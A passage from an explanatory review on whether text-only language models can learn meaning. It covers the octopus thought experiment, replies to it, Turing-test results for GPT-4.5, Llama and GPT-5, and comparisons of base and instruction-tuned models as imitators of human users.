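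A simpler remedy is to put the missing fact in the context. Lewis and colleagues gave their negotiators the item values at every token, so this kind of delusion doesn't explain their poor bargaining. The effect is small when the conversation makes the hidden fact clear. The menu dialogue is invented and the simulation involves no language, so neither shows how often real chatbots make this mistake.

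### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but not what speakers used them to communicate, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

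They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can send the sort of praise B usually sent, and A may be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies the meaning by assuming the sender has something in mind. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus would have to connect the words to real objects to devise a weapon, and it hasn't learned anything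 that lets it do so.

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, and that this supports their argument, because someone who knows what Java means can run one. Children also don't learn a language just by overhearing it. For example, Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German.

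The argument covers only models trained on text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or code that includes tests with expected results. By that standard, even the 2017 negotiation model was trained on a little more than text, because its training examples paired messages with item counts and final deals.

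Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it refers to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, a scent, but it would still be connected to payment, letters and delivery. People know what the word means even though nobody has considered all the possible stamps. On this view, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those roles.

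They also cite evidence that text contains more about the world than one might expect. One model trained only on text recovered important parts of the relationships between colours. In another study, a few examples were enough to connect a language model's concepts to the real world. If text does contain this much, the octopus may already have most of the structure it needs and lack only a few links to objects.

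Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference is part of the meaning of some words, and that these models lack much of what people know about the goals behind language, so they don't claim that the models understand language fully. They compare the octopus to people who lived before anyone knew the chemical composition of water, but for whom the word "water" still had meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen offer a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in a similar way.

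This reply works best for words that people already use. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises the harder problem of novel reference, where a model introduces a new name for something, so the name can't get its reference from earlier human use.

In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The title of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) shows that the sceptical position still has defenders. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that thought experiments alone can't settle the question, and that researchers should settle it by studying what models represent internally.

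Part of the dispute is about how to define "meaning", which no experiment will settle. On the practical question of how much a model needs besides text, the colour results support Piantadosi and Hill. But the results only show that a model can learn relations between words, and advising someone how to fight off a bear takes more than that.

### What large models show

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. The researchers instructed some models to play an introverted young person who used slang.

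| Machine | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

GPT-5 also reached at least 50% in a second version with 15-minute conversations. These models are far more coherent than the chatbots of 2017. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

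The test may not have been sensitive enough to settle Bender and Koller's question. Judges made small talk, which the octopus could handle, in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, though the judges who did this may have been more skilful to begin with.

Other results vary with the model and the setting. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges speaking Finnish with a newer model were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the judges could still have been somewhat better than chance at spotting the machine.

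Machine answers may differ from human ones even when people can't tell them apart. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that people found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at telling human answers from machine ones. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges pairs of transcripts, one between two people and one between a person and an AI. The detector GPTZero identified the human pair 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 78% of the time.

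It is also hard to say how much of this success comes from imitation. In their 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen tested the Instruct version of Llama, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. GPT-4.5 had further training too. Playing the character raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, and the models might have played it much worse without that training. Training on people's ratings also gives a model information about whether its words worked, which Bender and Koller count as more than text.

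Comparing base models with their further-trained versions helps to separate the effects of imitation from those of later training. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies to social media posts. Base models' replies were harder for classifiers to tell from people's than those of models trained to follow instructions. Even so, before the researchers selected among candidate replies, the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time for every model. A model with 70 billion parameters was no more human-like than the smaller ones.

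In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a base version of Qwen3.5-4B playing the user was also closer to real users than the further-trained version was. The difference was small (a divergence of 0.55 versus 0.60), and the experiment covered only one pair of models and one task. Naous and colleagues found that user simulators built from base models were better than those built from assistants at revealing a request gradually and at ending conversations, but about equally good at staying in role.

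In these comparisons, further training makes models less like people, so it can't be the only source of human-like conversation. UserLM-8b, trained only by imitation, also wrote more like real users than GPT-4o did. The incoherence of small chatbots in 2017 is therefore poor evidence that imitation itself is limited. It more likely came from their size and the small amount of text they learned from.

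Jones and Bergen didn't include a base model in their live Turing test, and these comparisons don't show how one would do. A base model also may not imitate only people. Ortega and colleagues noted as early as 2021 that the web contained text written by machines, so a model trained on more recent web text may also have learned from chatbots that were trained on reward.
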